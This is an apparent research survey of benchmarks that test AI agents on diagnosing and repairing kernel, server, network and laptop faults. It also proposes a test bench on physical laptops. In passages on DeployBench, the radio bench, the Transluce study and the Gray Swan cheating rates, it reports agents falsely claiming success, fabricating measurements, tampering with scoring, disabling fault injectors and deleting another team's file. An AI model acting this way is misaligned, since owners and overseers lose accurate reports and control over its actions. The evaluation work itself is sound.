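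The nearest substitute for a revert rate is the number of follow-ups, which are later fixes that name an earlier fix as the source of a bug. Beale found 0.021 to 0.024 follow-ups per fix within 30 days for three months of 2025, but 0.010 to 0.014 for May to July 2026. The new fixes may be better, or easier to get right. Developers may also be so busy with old bugs that they have not yet examined the new fixes, in which case the missing follow-ups should appear within one to two years. The figures cover all fixes, whether or not an AI helped.

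The number of fixes to older Linux kernel code tripled between April–September 2025 and the same months of 2026. The share with a reviewer's tag fell from 54% to 49%, and the share with a tester's tag fell from 11.8% to 6.9%. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, has cut back on reviewing outside the areas he maintains. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports him saying that AI-generated patch series have grown to half of what he sees in review. Torvalds has been more hopeful. He passed on a claim by the lead developer of BPF, which runs small sandboxed programs in the kernel, that BPF fixes now arrive faster than new bug reports.

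Review can catch mistakes that a reproducer misses. Among 1,099 Syzbot bugs whose fixes went through several versions, Bai and Zhang found that correctness was a reason for revision in 25% and an incomplete fix in 17%. Torvalds once complained that AI-generated fixes often added bloat instead of addressing the problem, according to TechSpot. But reviewers also miss mistakes. Beale cites earlier research in which 15–24% of sampled fixes for released operating systems were incorrect, so a developer's fix is an imperfect standard for judging an agent's. When an agent patches a driver on its owner's laptop, usually no expert reviews the patch.

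### From a virtual machine to a laptop

The agents in these tests start with much better information than an owner can usually give. A Syzbot report includes the kind of error, the crashing function and the chain of calls that led to it, and the reproducer triggers the fault on demand. An owner may know only that the Wi-Fi sometimes disappears after the computer wakes from sleep, a fault that may never crash the kernel.

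The selection of bugs adds to this advantage. Shehada and colleagues began with 6,088 Syzbot bugs and kept 143 after limiting the set to memory errors and checking that each crash was reproducible. Live-kBench also removes crashes that it cannot trigger reliably. These filters exclude the intermittent faults that an owner might have.

Virtual machines also make it easy to recover from a failed patch. If a patch stops the kernel from booting, the test software discards the machine and starts another. Testing a patch that compiled took about 20 minutes in Live-kBench, and an average kernel test cost $0.28. On a laptop, the user has to reboot after each failed kernel, perhaps with a rescue disk, and 25 repetitions could take an afternoon.

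Virtual hardware cannot reproduce many driver faults either. Syzkaller reached the Wacom bug by giving the driver a packet length that a working tablet would be unlikely to report. Torvalds's black screen depended on the memory layout of a real graphics card, so a virtual machine without that card would not have shown it. Driver faults can also depend on timing, heat, power states and faulty firmware.

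An owner can, though, catch some bad patches that the benchmarks miss. A patch that prevents a crash by making the driver exit early can pass all 25 runs, because the test checks only whether the kernel crashes. On a laptop, the same patch might stop the Wi-Fi card from working, which the owner would quickly notice.

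## Tests on running systems with planted faults

Engineers who keep online services running, like the owner of a faulty laptop, often have no reproducer of the kind used in the kernel tests. To test agents on this kind of work, researchers start a working service, plant a fault in it and leave an agent to find the cause and repair it. Because the researchers know the root cause, they can check the diagnosis as well as the result. No person helps the agent, so these tests are a stricter measure of autonomy than the case reports.

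### Separate scores for diagnosis and repair

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind. The services run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of servers. Many of the faults are ordinary configuration mistakes, such as a wrong network port. Others affect the operating system or a disk, and some problems combine two faults.

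The researchers plant defects that an agent can repair, such as a wrong port number. They avoid planting symptoms, such as network packets dropped by a testing tool, because the only cure is to switch off the tool. They also hide the software that plants the faults, because agents in some earlier benchmarks could find and disable it.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis. An AI judge compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. A diagnosis passes with seven or more yes answers. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge agreed with a human expert on 95. The agent then carries out its repair, and the test software checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again.

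Each agent tried every problem three times. Stratus is an agent designed for this work. The last column comes from runs in which the researchers added harmless disturbances.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
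| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Agents repaired the fault in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and the disturbances, and in 22–62% of cases after a wrong one. Without disturbances, about one in five of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about three in ten for Stratus using the same model.

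Some of these repairs worked because the agent recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that often helps, such as a restart. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a script that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems. In other cases, the agent saw that the fault persisted and revised its diagnosis. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made 3.8 repair attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. The diagnosis score records only the first answer, so it doesn't reflect what the agent learned later.

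The agents were fairly careful before changing anything. On average, they ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change to the system.

Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault correctly 28% of the time on 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, compared with 61% on problems taken from those benchmarks. In one of the new problems, a program gives up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief load on the processor makes every request time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after that load has gone. Problems of this type combine such a setting with a limit on processor time or memory. Agents reliably found the bad setting, but no run identified both the setting and the limit. The percentages for the new problems are rough because there were only 13, and Claude Code even did better on them with disturbances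 (49%) than without.

### The first plausible suspect

The disturbances imitate the background noise of a real service, such as a program that crashes and restarts itself or a brief network slowdown. Two of them started every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. They lowered every agent's diagnosis score by 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude Code's repair rate hardly changed, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 often ran out of time, and its repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

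In the session logs, agents settled on the first anomaly that looked like a cause, whether it was a planted disturbance or a normal feature of the service. In one problem, a web shop's front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit and raised it, while Claude Code blamed the software that records requests. In another problem, a changed password locked a program out of its database. One agent several times mentioned the command that sets the password but still blamed a lack of memory.

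The agents did especially badly on a disk that returned intermittent read errors. A database on the affected server crashed with the message "read: input/output error". Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times without disturbances, and none of them suspected the disk. They blamed the programs that reported the error, or blamed users for overloading one of those programs. None proposed running `dmesg` or reading the disk's health record with `smartctl`, though `smartctl` might have shown a healthy disk because the test seems to create the errors in software. On a personal computer, an agent that reinstalls a crashing program while the drive is failing could use up time in which the owner could still copy the files.

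*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour tunnel vision. Its benchmark consists of 120 historical bugs, not planted faults, from 11 large programs that run across many servers. Instead of a running system, the agent receives the original bug report and the source code from before the fix. It has to identify the defective blocks of code but not repair them.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 86% of the files that contained the defects but only 73% of the defective blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 found 72% of the blocks. What the bug report said made a large difference. Among reports that did not show where the program had crashed, GPT-6 Astra found 95% of the blocks if the text named a defective function, and 66% if it named neither the function nor the file.

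One report about ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers, emphasised the quorum, the group of servers that must agree on a decision. Agents often searched only the `quorum` folder, but the defect was in a file outside it. In another ZooKeeper case, agents read the same log in successful and failed runs. In the successful runs they searched it for "Exception" and found the decisive error, while in the failed runs they looked at particular lines or searched for messages about elections between servers.

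To measure how often agents changed direction, Jiang and colleagues counted the runs in which the final answer lay outside the first two source files the agent opened. This happened in 26 of 124 runs (21%). An agent that opens the right file first has no reason to leave it, so a low figure is not necessarily bad. Runs in which the agent changed direction succeeded less often (9 of 26, compared with 71 of the other 98), probably because agents changed direction mainly on harder bugs. The 21% figure may not describe current agents, because 103 of the 124 runs used a harness that the main comparison paired only with two older models.

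### Complaints about faults that do not exist

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents check what a user tells them. It uses eight emulated networks, with 4 to 32 devices each, and 200 trouble tickets. Of these tickets, 80 describe a real fault accurately, 24 blame a healthy device, 24 give the wrong cause, and 72 report a fault on a network that works.

Three agents took the test: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6; SADE, which adds troubleshooting playbooks to the same model; and ReAct, a simple agent loop running GPT-5. Each agent worked through all the tickets three times. The agents investigated the network and proposed repairs but did not make them. An AI judge graded their answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and explanation.

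The average score was 0.93 on accurate tickets, 0.96 on tickets that named the wrong device and 0.91 on tickets that gave the wrong cause. These averages show that wrong tickets did little harm when something was broken, though they are not success rates. A stopped service or a missing route leaves evidence, and the agents relied on that evidence rather than the ticket. Claude Code did the same when it contradicted Brown's account of how much memory the BIOS could handle.

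On healthy networks, the average score fell to 0.82. The agents reported a fault in 105 of the 617 runs that produced an answer (17%). SADE did so in 24% of its runs, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. In those runs, the agents usually disproved the symptom in the ticket but still accepted the user's assumption that something was broken. They kept looking until they found a harmless peculiarity of the network, then presented it as the root cause. SADE's playbooks, which help it find real faults, probably also gave it more things to find on a healthy network.

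The researchers then rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in several styles. The networks stayed healthy throughout, so only the wording changed. The percentages for invented faults leave out runs without an answer.

| Style of the false ticket | Invented a fault, all agents | Invented a fault, Claude Code | No answer, Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 11% | 8% |
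| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| Non-technical and apologetic, names no cause | 31% | 20% | 21% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% | 51% | 43% |
| Non-technical, unsure, no device names or addresses | 47% | 74% | 49% |

If unanswered runs count as failures, Claude Code reached the right conclusion on about 82% of the technical tickets but only about 13% of the vaguest ones. Users' confidence did not make it less accurate. An agent can test and rule out a claim that a particular router port is failing, but it has nothing specific to test in a complaint like "the internet keeps hiccuping".

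Home users tend to write the second kind of complaint, since few know their router's address. Personal computers also have many harmless oddities that an agent can mistake for the cause. On the freezing Windows laptop, Codex discounted the Thunderbolt errors only after comparing failed wake-ups with successful ones. An agent that skips this comparison and has administrator rights may change a setting that was fine and cause a new fault. Naming the device and the time of the last failure in the first message takes little effort and gives the agent something to check.

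Tseng and colleagues rewrote only the tickets for healthy networks, so their test doesn't show whether vague wording also makes real faults harder to find. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

One of the false tickets was a complaint that a gateway drops out for a few seconds at random. The researchers had confirmed that the gateway was stable, so "nothing is wrong" was the correct answer. At home nobody has confirmed this, and a gateway with an intermittent fault looks exactly like a stable one between failures. An agent there can honestly report only that it found no fault while it was looking. It could also provide a script that records the next failure, like the one Codex wrote for the Windows laptop.

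### Faults that nobody announces

In these tests, the agent is told that there is a problem, but in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) it has to detect problems itself. The test software plants about 60 faults in a running web shop or train-booking service over an hour, at an increasing rate, and removes each one after 4 to 12 minutes. The test continues for another half hour without new faults. Every two minutes, the software starts the agent with a list of all alerts so far and the agent's own notes, and gives it at most 110 seconds to work. On average, about six faults are active at once, and in one of the three services, 76% of the alerts could belong to more than one active fault.

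An agent earns a third of the credit for linking a fault to an alert in an incident report, a third for naming the right service and the defective part, and a third for repairing the fault before the software removes it. Each step counts only if the agent has completed the earlier ones. An agent that linked every fault to an alert but did nothing else would score 33.3 out of 100.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group the alerts and calls an AI model, Kimi K2.5, once per round to diagnose the faults and plan repairs. A script without AI came second with 33.5. It looks up each type of alert in a table and carries out one action, such as a restart or a return to the previous version. Claude Code scored 13.4 and 14.3 with the two models in the test, and Codex scored 8.1 and 20.4. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only the best method took any fault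 through all three steps, and it did so three times.

The first step is the most interesting for autonomy because the repair accounts contain no example of it. Claude Code and Codex linked 23–50% of the faults to an alert, although no person had described a problem. But a timer started them, and they relied on 44 alert rules that people had written to monitor the services. A laptop has few such rules, so an agent that only reads alerts would not have noticed Keerth's battery running out, for example.

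The low repair rate probably understates what agents can do with more time, and an owner can usually give an agent an afternoon for one fault. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but first made two useless configuration changes and proposed a third that the software rejected. It then returned the service to its previous version two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, too late for the repair to take effect. In shorter runs with only five faults, which stayed until the end, the ReAct agent repaired 50% of them, compared with 0.6% in the main test. Other conditions differed too, so the lighter load does not explain the whole gap. The agents were also limited by their tools and models. Claude Code and Codex had to work without their usual terminal, and both models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are inexpensive.

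Tian and colleagues also compared the disruption to users with that in a run where nobody intervened. Users suffered 32% more disruption with Codex and Kimi K2.5 than with no agent, and 14% less with Codex and GPT-5.6 Luna. One method, Orbit, never changed the services, but its figures were still 7% and 1% below those of the run without an agent, so differences of that size are evidently due to chance.

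### False reports of success

The 51 tasks in *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) resemble getting difficult software to run on a new Linux machine, though they contain no planted faults. The agent receives a research paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and has 10 to 60 minutes to make the program work. A hidden test then runs a small version of an experiment from the paper. Twenty-two tasks need a graphics processor whose drivers the agent has to install. Five require a custom Linux kernel that starts inside a second virtual machine, and ten involve programs from 2011 to 2018 that modern systems may no longer support.

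GPT-5.3-Codex did best, passing 26 of the 51 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14, while Grok 4.20 managed only six and GPT-5.4-Mini four. On the kernel tasks, the average pass rate was 24%. An AI agent examined the failed machines and found five recurring causes:

- missing packages or incompatible versions
- missing graphics drivers, or libraries that did not match them
- programs that did not compile
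- missing or misplaced files
- virtual machines, kernels or services that did not start

The 19 tasks that every model failed combined 3.5 of these causes on average, so fixing one problem only exposed the next.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own with time left, and in 60 of those it wrote a note reporting success. GPT-5.3-Codex falsely reported success 12 times, so even if it also reported success on every task it passed, nearly a third of its success reports were false.

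These agents had usually run a test, but it didn't check what the task required. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex installed a library for training language models and tried it on a toy model of its own. The toy model worked and the agent declared success, but the paper's experiment needed other packages that the agent had never installed. The "VERIFIED" message from Brown's flash tool was misleading in a similar way.

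When a command failed, the agent read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in successful runs, compared with 36% in failed runs. In failed runs, it more often waited or tried the same thing again. One old storage program did not compile because it relied on functions that a newer library had dropped. GPT-5.4-Mini patched the easy parts, stopped and truthfully reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that supplied the missing functions, changed eight other files and passed.

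### Tests nearer to a personal computer

Some benchmarks come closer to hardware or to a desktop. *InfraBench* (2026) has 12 repair tasks on server infrastructure. Nearly every agent could bring back a server through its remote power controls, but the researchers warn that this one task does not show broad competence with hardware. Results for recovering a RAID 10 array, a group of disks that keeps two copies of the data, ranged from complete failure to full marks. Agents were also weak at cleaning up after a repair, although only two tasks measured this.

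Windows benchmarks mostly test ordinary use. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), *Windows Agent Arena* runs Windows 11 in virtual machines and asks agents to edit documents, browse the web and manage files. *WindowsWorld* (2026) covers office work across several programs and allows only mouse and keyboard actions, so an agent could not repair a driver there. For Linux, the company SadServers offers troubleshooting exercises as tests for AI agents, but it advertises them as system administration tasks for organisations rather than repairs to home computers. Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, runs in containers, which share the host computer's kernel, so the agent has no driver or firmware of its own to repair.

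In one of Li and colleagues' business tasks, an employee's office Wi-Fi disconnects every few minutes. The agent opens a support ticket and recommends reconnecting and restarting the laptop, but it does not operate the laptop itself.

*VIGIL* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on 100 company computers, all the same HP model running Windows. Employees took their IT problems to an agent before asking human support staff. Because the problems were real, nobody knew the root causes in advance. The researchers compared the agent's sessions with similar cases from more than 60,000 that human staff had resolved. No published benchmark seems to use physical consumer hardware with planted faults.

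### From server clusters to a laptop

The repair rates are hard to apply to a laptop because they depend heavily on the test. In *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, three models that reason before answering repaired all five incidents, while three without this ability repaired one each. By contrast, *ITBench-AA* (2026), by Artificial Analysis and IBM, reports scores below 50% for leading models that only had to diagnose faults in Kubernetes systems.

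The tests agree better on where agents go wrong. Agents usually get close to the fault and then misjudge whether they have found it, or whether there is one at all. Most of the tested models date from the first half of 2026 or are inexpensive, so current agents may make these mistakes less often. But GPT-6 Astra missed more than a quarter of the defective code in Jiang and colleagues' test.

Evaluators can rebuild a cluster or an emulated network with a script, but such systems lack much of what makes a laptop hard to repair. The emulated networks use software links instead of physical cables, and no agent has to ask a person to reseat a memory module or say whether the speaker still crackles.

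Like the kernel benchmarks, these tests favour faults that appear reliably. Tian and colleagues catalogued a planted code or configuration fault only if it caused at least four server errors a minute, ten new log errors a minute or a restart during a five-minute trial. A fault that appears once a week, such as a laptop failing to wake, would not qualify. The failing disk in SREGym, which produces intermittent errors, is a partial exception, and no agent diagnosed it.

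The evaluators lose nothing when an agent damages a test system. Wang and colleagues use a new virtual machine for every task, and Tseng and colleagues never carry out the proposed repairs. Tian and colleagues halve the score of an agent that attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, and no agent attempted one. But these agents could change the services only through a fixed set of tools, none of which could run `rm -rf` on a home directory. Their clean record is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave with a terminal on a computer that holds the only copy of its owner's photographs.

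## How to test agents on real consumer machines

Most of the equipment and methods needed to test repairs on real laptops already exist. Operating-system developers run automated tests on physical machines, and researchers have published ways to plant faults and catch false claims of success. Nobody seems to have combined these to test computer repair, so the design below is a proposal. The table shows which of its parts have a published precedent.

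| Part of the test | Published methods | Proposed additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults | Planted faults that evaluators confirm before the run; complaints about healthy systems | A random draw from owners' recent reports; private faults; defective parts |
| Bench | Remote power, an emulated keyboard, screen capture, a BIOS rewritten before each run | A camera, a switchable battery, personal files that the agent could damage |
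| Comparisons | A script that only restarts things | A person with a search engine; a technician |
| Scores | Separate marks for diagnosis and repair; independent checks of the agent's claims | Later re-tests; interventions by kind |

### Choosing the faults

The proposed test has 36 cases. In 24, a software or firmware change can fix or work around the fault. Six laptops have a defective part, and six have nothing wrong with them.

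The 24 curable faults come from problems that owners of one popular laptop model have reported in the last three months. Evaluators sort the reports by layer and operating system, then draw at random from each group until they have enough faults they can reproduce. Without random selection, they would tend to pick faults that make a good story, as owners do when choosing which repairs to write about.

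| Layer | Windows | Linux | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings | 2 | 2 | Sound goes to a device that is no longer connected |
| System services | 2 | 2 | Bluetooth stops after an update |
| Driver | 4 | 4 | Wi-Fi disappears after sleep |
| Kernel | 1 | 1 | The laptop hangs at startup since the last update |
| Firmware | 2 | 2 | The laptop does not wake when a dock is connected |
| Two layers at once | 1 | 1 | A wrong setting hides a faulty driver |

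Testing on macOS would need its own set of Macs. On Windows, an agent can't rebuild the kernel or most drivers, so the best repair available may be to roll back to an earlier driver version. Evaluators should decide before the first run which outcomes count as root-cause repairs and which count as workarounds.

Half of the 24 faults come from public forums and bug trackers. The other half come from repair shops and from owners who agree not to post about the fault until the test is over. Gray Swan, which launched a set of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, likewise keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The evaluators can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each fault description in advance to prove later that they did not swap faults after seeing the results.

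After planting a fault, testers have to confirm that it is there. Tseng and colleagues did this on their emulated networks by running a set of commands and checking the output. On a laptop, the check should also measure how often the fault appears, which may take a hundred boots if it is intermittent.

Repair shops can supply the defective parts, such as a memory module with a bad cell, a failing drive, a worn battery, or a fan with a broken wire. The agent should name the part, tell the owner to back up the files if the drive is at risk, and stop. The healthy machines should come with a sincere but mistaken complaint, because agents often invented a fault when Tseng and colleagues gave them a healthy network.

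### The bench

Qubes OS's *Automated OS testing on physical laptops* (2022) describes a test bench that already does much of what a repair test needs. Qubes OS is a security-focused operating system, and its developers wanted to test features such as sleep that don't work realistically in a virtual machine. Each laptop has its own Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which imitates a USB keyboard and mouse and records the laptop's screen output through the HDMI port. Another Raspberry Pi controls a power strip. The developers removed the laptops' batteries, so switching off the strip shuts down even a laptop that has frozen.

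Switching the laptops back on was harder. One started by itself when the power returned, and others responded to a signal over the network. Where neither method worked, the developers mounted a small motor over the power button. Every laptop needed a slightly different setup, which is one reason to use identical machines. With four identical laptops and a spare, evaluators can also run several attempts at once and move a case to another laptop if they suspect a result depends on one particular machine.

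*Hardware setup for testing Qubes OS via openQA* (2023) describes a similar bench that the firmware company 3mdeb built for a desktop board. Before every run, a controller turns the board off and rewrites its BIOS through an external programmer, which takes at least a minute. A program then compares the screen with stored screenshots and sends keystrokes when they match. One logged run, including installing the operating system, took half an hour.

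3mdeb's script rewrites only the BIOS region of the chip and assumes the rest is intact. A repair agent might also update the firmware of the drive or the embedded controller, so evaluators need to compare those versions after each run. They also restore the disk from an image. Mesa's *Bare-metal CI* describes the same principle for Linux graphics drivers, with the test computer controlling each board's power to return it to a clean state. CI-tron's *Installation and development* shows a wiring layout with one gateway computer, smart plugs and a USB hub with switchable ports.

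Three changes would make these benches suitable for repairs. The first is a camera pointed at the screen under a fixed lamp. HDMI capture records what the graphics chip sends to an external monitor, so it can miss a fault in the laptop's own panel, and connecting a second screen may change the fault. A camera also helps distinguish a laptop with a black screen from one that is off. 3mdeb's script checks for a video signal to determine whether the board is on, so a display fault could produce a wrong result. 3mdeb notes that reading the power light would be more reliable.

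Each test laptop also needs its battery installed, with a switch to disconnect it. Codex investigated a Windows laptop that kept freezing, and disconnecting the battery was the only reliable remedy. Testing that laptop without its battery would have hidden the fault. Some laptops also slow down or crash without a battery.

Each disk image should contain data an owner would miss, such as a few thousand photographs, saved passwords and a half-written letter. The evaluators invent the contents and record a checksum for every file. If an agent deletes the home directory, they can then measure the damage, and no one loses real data.

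An agent's score will depend partly on how much of the test bench it may use. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents running six models on four tasks that involved setting up wireless links on real radio equipment. In one condition, the models used an ordinary coding agent with the hardware attached. In the other, they had prepared tools, measuring instruments, expert notes and a checking program that named the device at fault. The models completed 13 of 24 runs in the first condition and 19 of 24 in the second. On the hardest task, completed runs rose from one in six to five in six. The researchers introduced all the aids together, so the gain can't be credited to the instruments alone.

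The main runs of a repair test should resemble a repair at home. The agent runs on the faulty laptop, and a human assistant presses buttons, moves cables and describes the screen when the agent asks, but offers no opinions. In a second, smaller set of runs, the agent works from another computer and controls the laptop's power and keyboard, a camera and a BIOS programmer itself. If the agent does much better in the second set, much of the help that owners give is physical work and observation that equipment could do instead.

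An agent with that much control needs limits it cannot override. When Shah and colleagues asked agents to transmit a simple radio signal, those without the prepared tools used up to roughly 80 times the requested power (about 19 decibels above it). With the limit built into the tools, every run kept to the requested level. A repair bench needs similar limits, for example on processor voltages.

### What to compare the agent with

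Whether it is impressive for an agent to fix 15 of 24 faults depends on how many would have gone away anyway. The easiest comparison is a restart with no other action, repeated five times for each fault. On Windows, evaluators should use the Restart command, because an ordinary shutdown may save part of the system's state and load it again. If a restart fixes six of the 24 faults, they should report the agent's results separately for the other 18. Restarting alone can produce a good score, as the restart script did in one of the server benchmarks.

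The second comparison is with an everyday computer user who has a search engine but no repair training. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. The evaluators have to switch this off, or they would be comparing one AI with another. A person can't attempt the same fault five times, because they would remember the solution. Eighteen people who each take four different cases would give every case two attempts.

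Six technicians could each take six cases, which would add one attempt by a technician to every case. They would get the same complaint and two-hour limit as the agent, and would write down a diagnosis before opening the laptop. After that, they could swap parts themselves, which the agent can do only through its assistant.

The technicians' results are most useful for the faults that the agent fails to repair. If the technicians can't repair the firmware faults either, the agent's failures on them show little about AI. If the technicians repair nearly all of them in ten minutes, the agent has a weakness that a low overall score would not reveal. Comparing the agent with people who use search engines shows what it adds for a typical owner, which may be time saved rather than a better result.

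### Scoring a run

| Score | How the evaluators decide |
| --- | --- |
| Root cause named | They compare the agent's written diagnosis with the known cause |
| Symptom gone | They do what the owner was trying to do |
| Fault still gone later | They repeat boots or sleep cycles, and test again after a week |
| Nothing else broken | They compare files, settings, devices and firmware versions with records from before the run |
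| Interventions | They log each one with its time, as physical help, information, judgement or approval |
| Time and cost | They record the agent's time, the assistant's time and the charges for the model |
| Agent's report true | They check every statement in its closing message |

Existing tests with planted faults score diagnosis and repair separately. Tseng and colleagues add a score for reasoning, which an AI judge assigns using the agent's answer and a summary of its commands and their output. The judge can then check whether the agent observed what it reports, which helps distinguish a finding from a lucky guess. One agent on the radio bench correctly observed that a device's processor was not running but blamed the wiring.

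Evaluators should check whether the symptom is gone by using the laptop as its owner would. The checking program on the radio bench accepted larger timing errors than a commercial receiver did, so Shah and colleagues graded the hardest task with the receiver. For a Wi-Fi fault, a ten-minute video call is a better test than one successful `ping`.

The evaluators can use the laptop for other runs during the week before the follow-up test. They first save the repaired disk and BIOS as images, and after the week they restore the images and install any updates released in the meantime. Some workarounds will fail at this point because an update overwrites them.

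Evaluators can grade damage on the four levels used in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor (a recoverable loss), 17% as significant (recoverable with real effort or expense) and 3% as severe (irreversible or critical). Nobody has verified the reports, so the percentages aren't a forecast, but the levels suit computer repair well. A leftover log file is negligible, a changed power setting is minor, a laptop that needs a new installation is significant, and lost photographs with no backup are severe. The results should list the number of incidents at each level instead of an average.

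Healthy laptops and laptops with defective parts need their own scoring rules. On a healthy laptop, the agent passes if it reports that it found no fault and leaves the settings alone. On a laptop with a defective part, it passes if it names the part. A workaround, such as telling Linux to avoid a bad area of memory, earns credit only if the agent also tells the owner that the part is failing.

### Whether the agent's report is true

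A false report of success can do more harm than a reported failure, because an owner who is wrongly told that the drive is healthy may put off making a backup.

On the radio bench, a run counted as complete only if the reported values met the targets and an independent check of the hardware supported them. In 7 of the 24 runs without the prepared tools, the values met the targets but the check failed. All seven came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and were the only runs those models failed in that condition. The models wrote the expected result into the program, generated a "measurement" in software or gave a value that no measurement could have produced. The four larger models also failed four runs, but made no unsupported claims of success. With the prepared tools, unsupported claims fell to four, again all from the small models.

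In ordinary programming, severe cases seem to be rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to search real sessions for agents that overstated their success. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. In one public session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not get to work. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, so these figures exclude milder exaggeration. Because the judge had only transcripts, it also could not have detected an agent that sincerely reported a working sound card while the speaker was silent.

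Asking the agent whether it fixed the fault is a weak check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. When researchers asked the models about the cheating, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.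 The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
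| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

The range is so wide that we can't assume a finding about one agent's honesty holds for another. These are not rates of false reports, though, since an agent can cheat and openly describe what it did, or follow every rule and still be wrong about the result because its own test was too easy. Gray Swan's scenarios are also not laptop repairs. The closest equivalent would be an agent that is asked to stop a disk warning and switches off the notification.

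A repair test should count false reports directly, using two figures: the share of success reports that are false and the share of failures the agent admits. Suppose an agent repairs 60 of 120 faults and reports success on 75, including all 60 it repaired. Fifteen of its 75 success reports are false, so an owner who reads "fixed" should expect it to be wrong one time in five. The agent also admitted 45 of its 60 failures, or 75%. Both figures are necessary, because an agent that always reports failure would never falsely claim success. The closing message should also let the agent say that it changed something but could not test it.

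### Three calculations

The number of clean boots needed to confirm a repair depends on how often the fault appeared before. If it appeared in 20% of boots, an unrepaired laptop has an 80% chance of starting cleanly each time. Its chance of *n* clean boots in a row is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for 13 boots and 4.4% for 14. An evaluator who wants less than a 5% chance of passing an unrepaired laptop therefore needs 14 clean boots in a row.

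| Share of boots with the fault | Clean boots needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that each boot is independent and that the evaluators know the true share of boots that show the fault. An owner who saw the fault in two of ten boots has only a rough estimate, with an exact 95% interval from 2.5% to 56%. At 2.5%, the owner would need nearly 120 clean boots. The evaluators can avoid this problem by counting how often the fault appears over many boots before the agent starts. Even then, about one useless repair in 23 would pass the 14-boot test. With 21 boots, fewer than one in 100 would pass.

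The same arithmetic gives the number of successes needed to show that an agent is dependable. An agent with a success rate of exactly 95% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of succeeding *n* times in a row, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. An agent therefore needs 59 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 95%. If it fails once, it needs 93 attempts in total.

This standard is hard to meet even for an excellent agent. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 attempts without a failure. The attempts must also be on 59 different faults, drawn at random. A test with 24 faults is too small, because even if the agent repaired all 24 at the first attempt, the evaluators could only conclude that its success rate is above about 88%.

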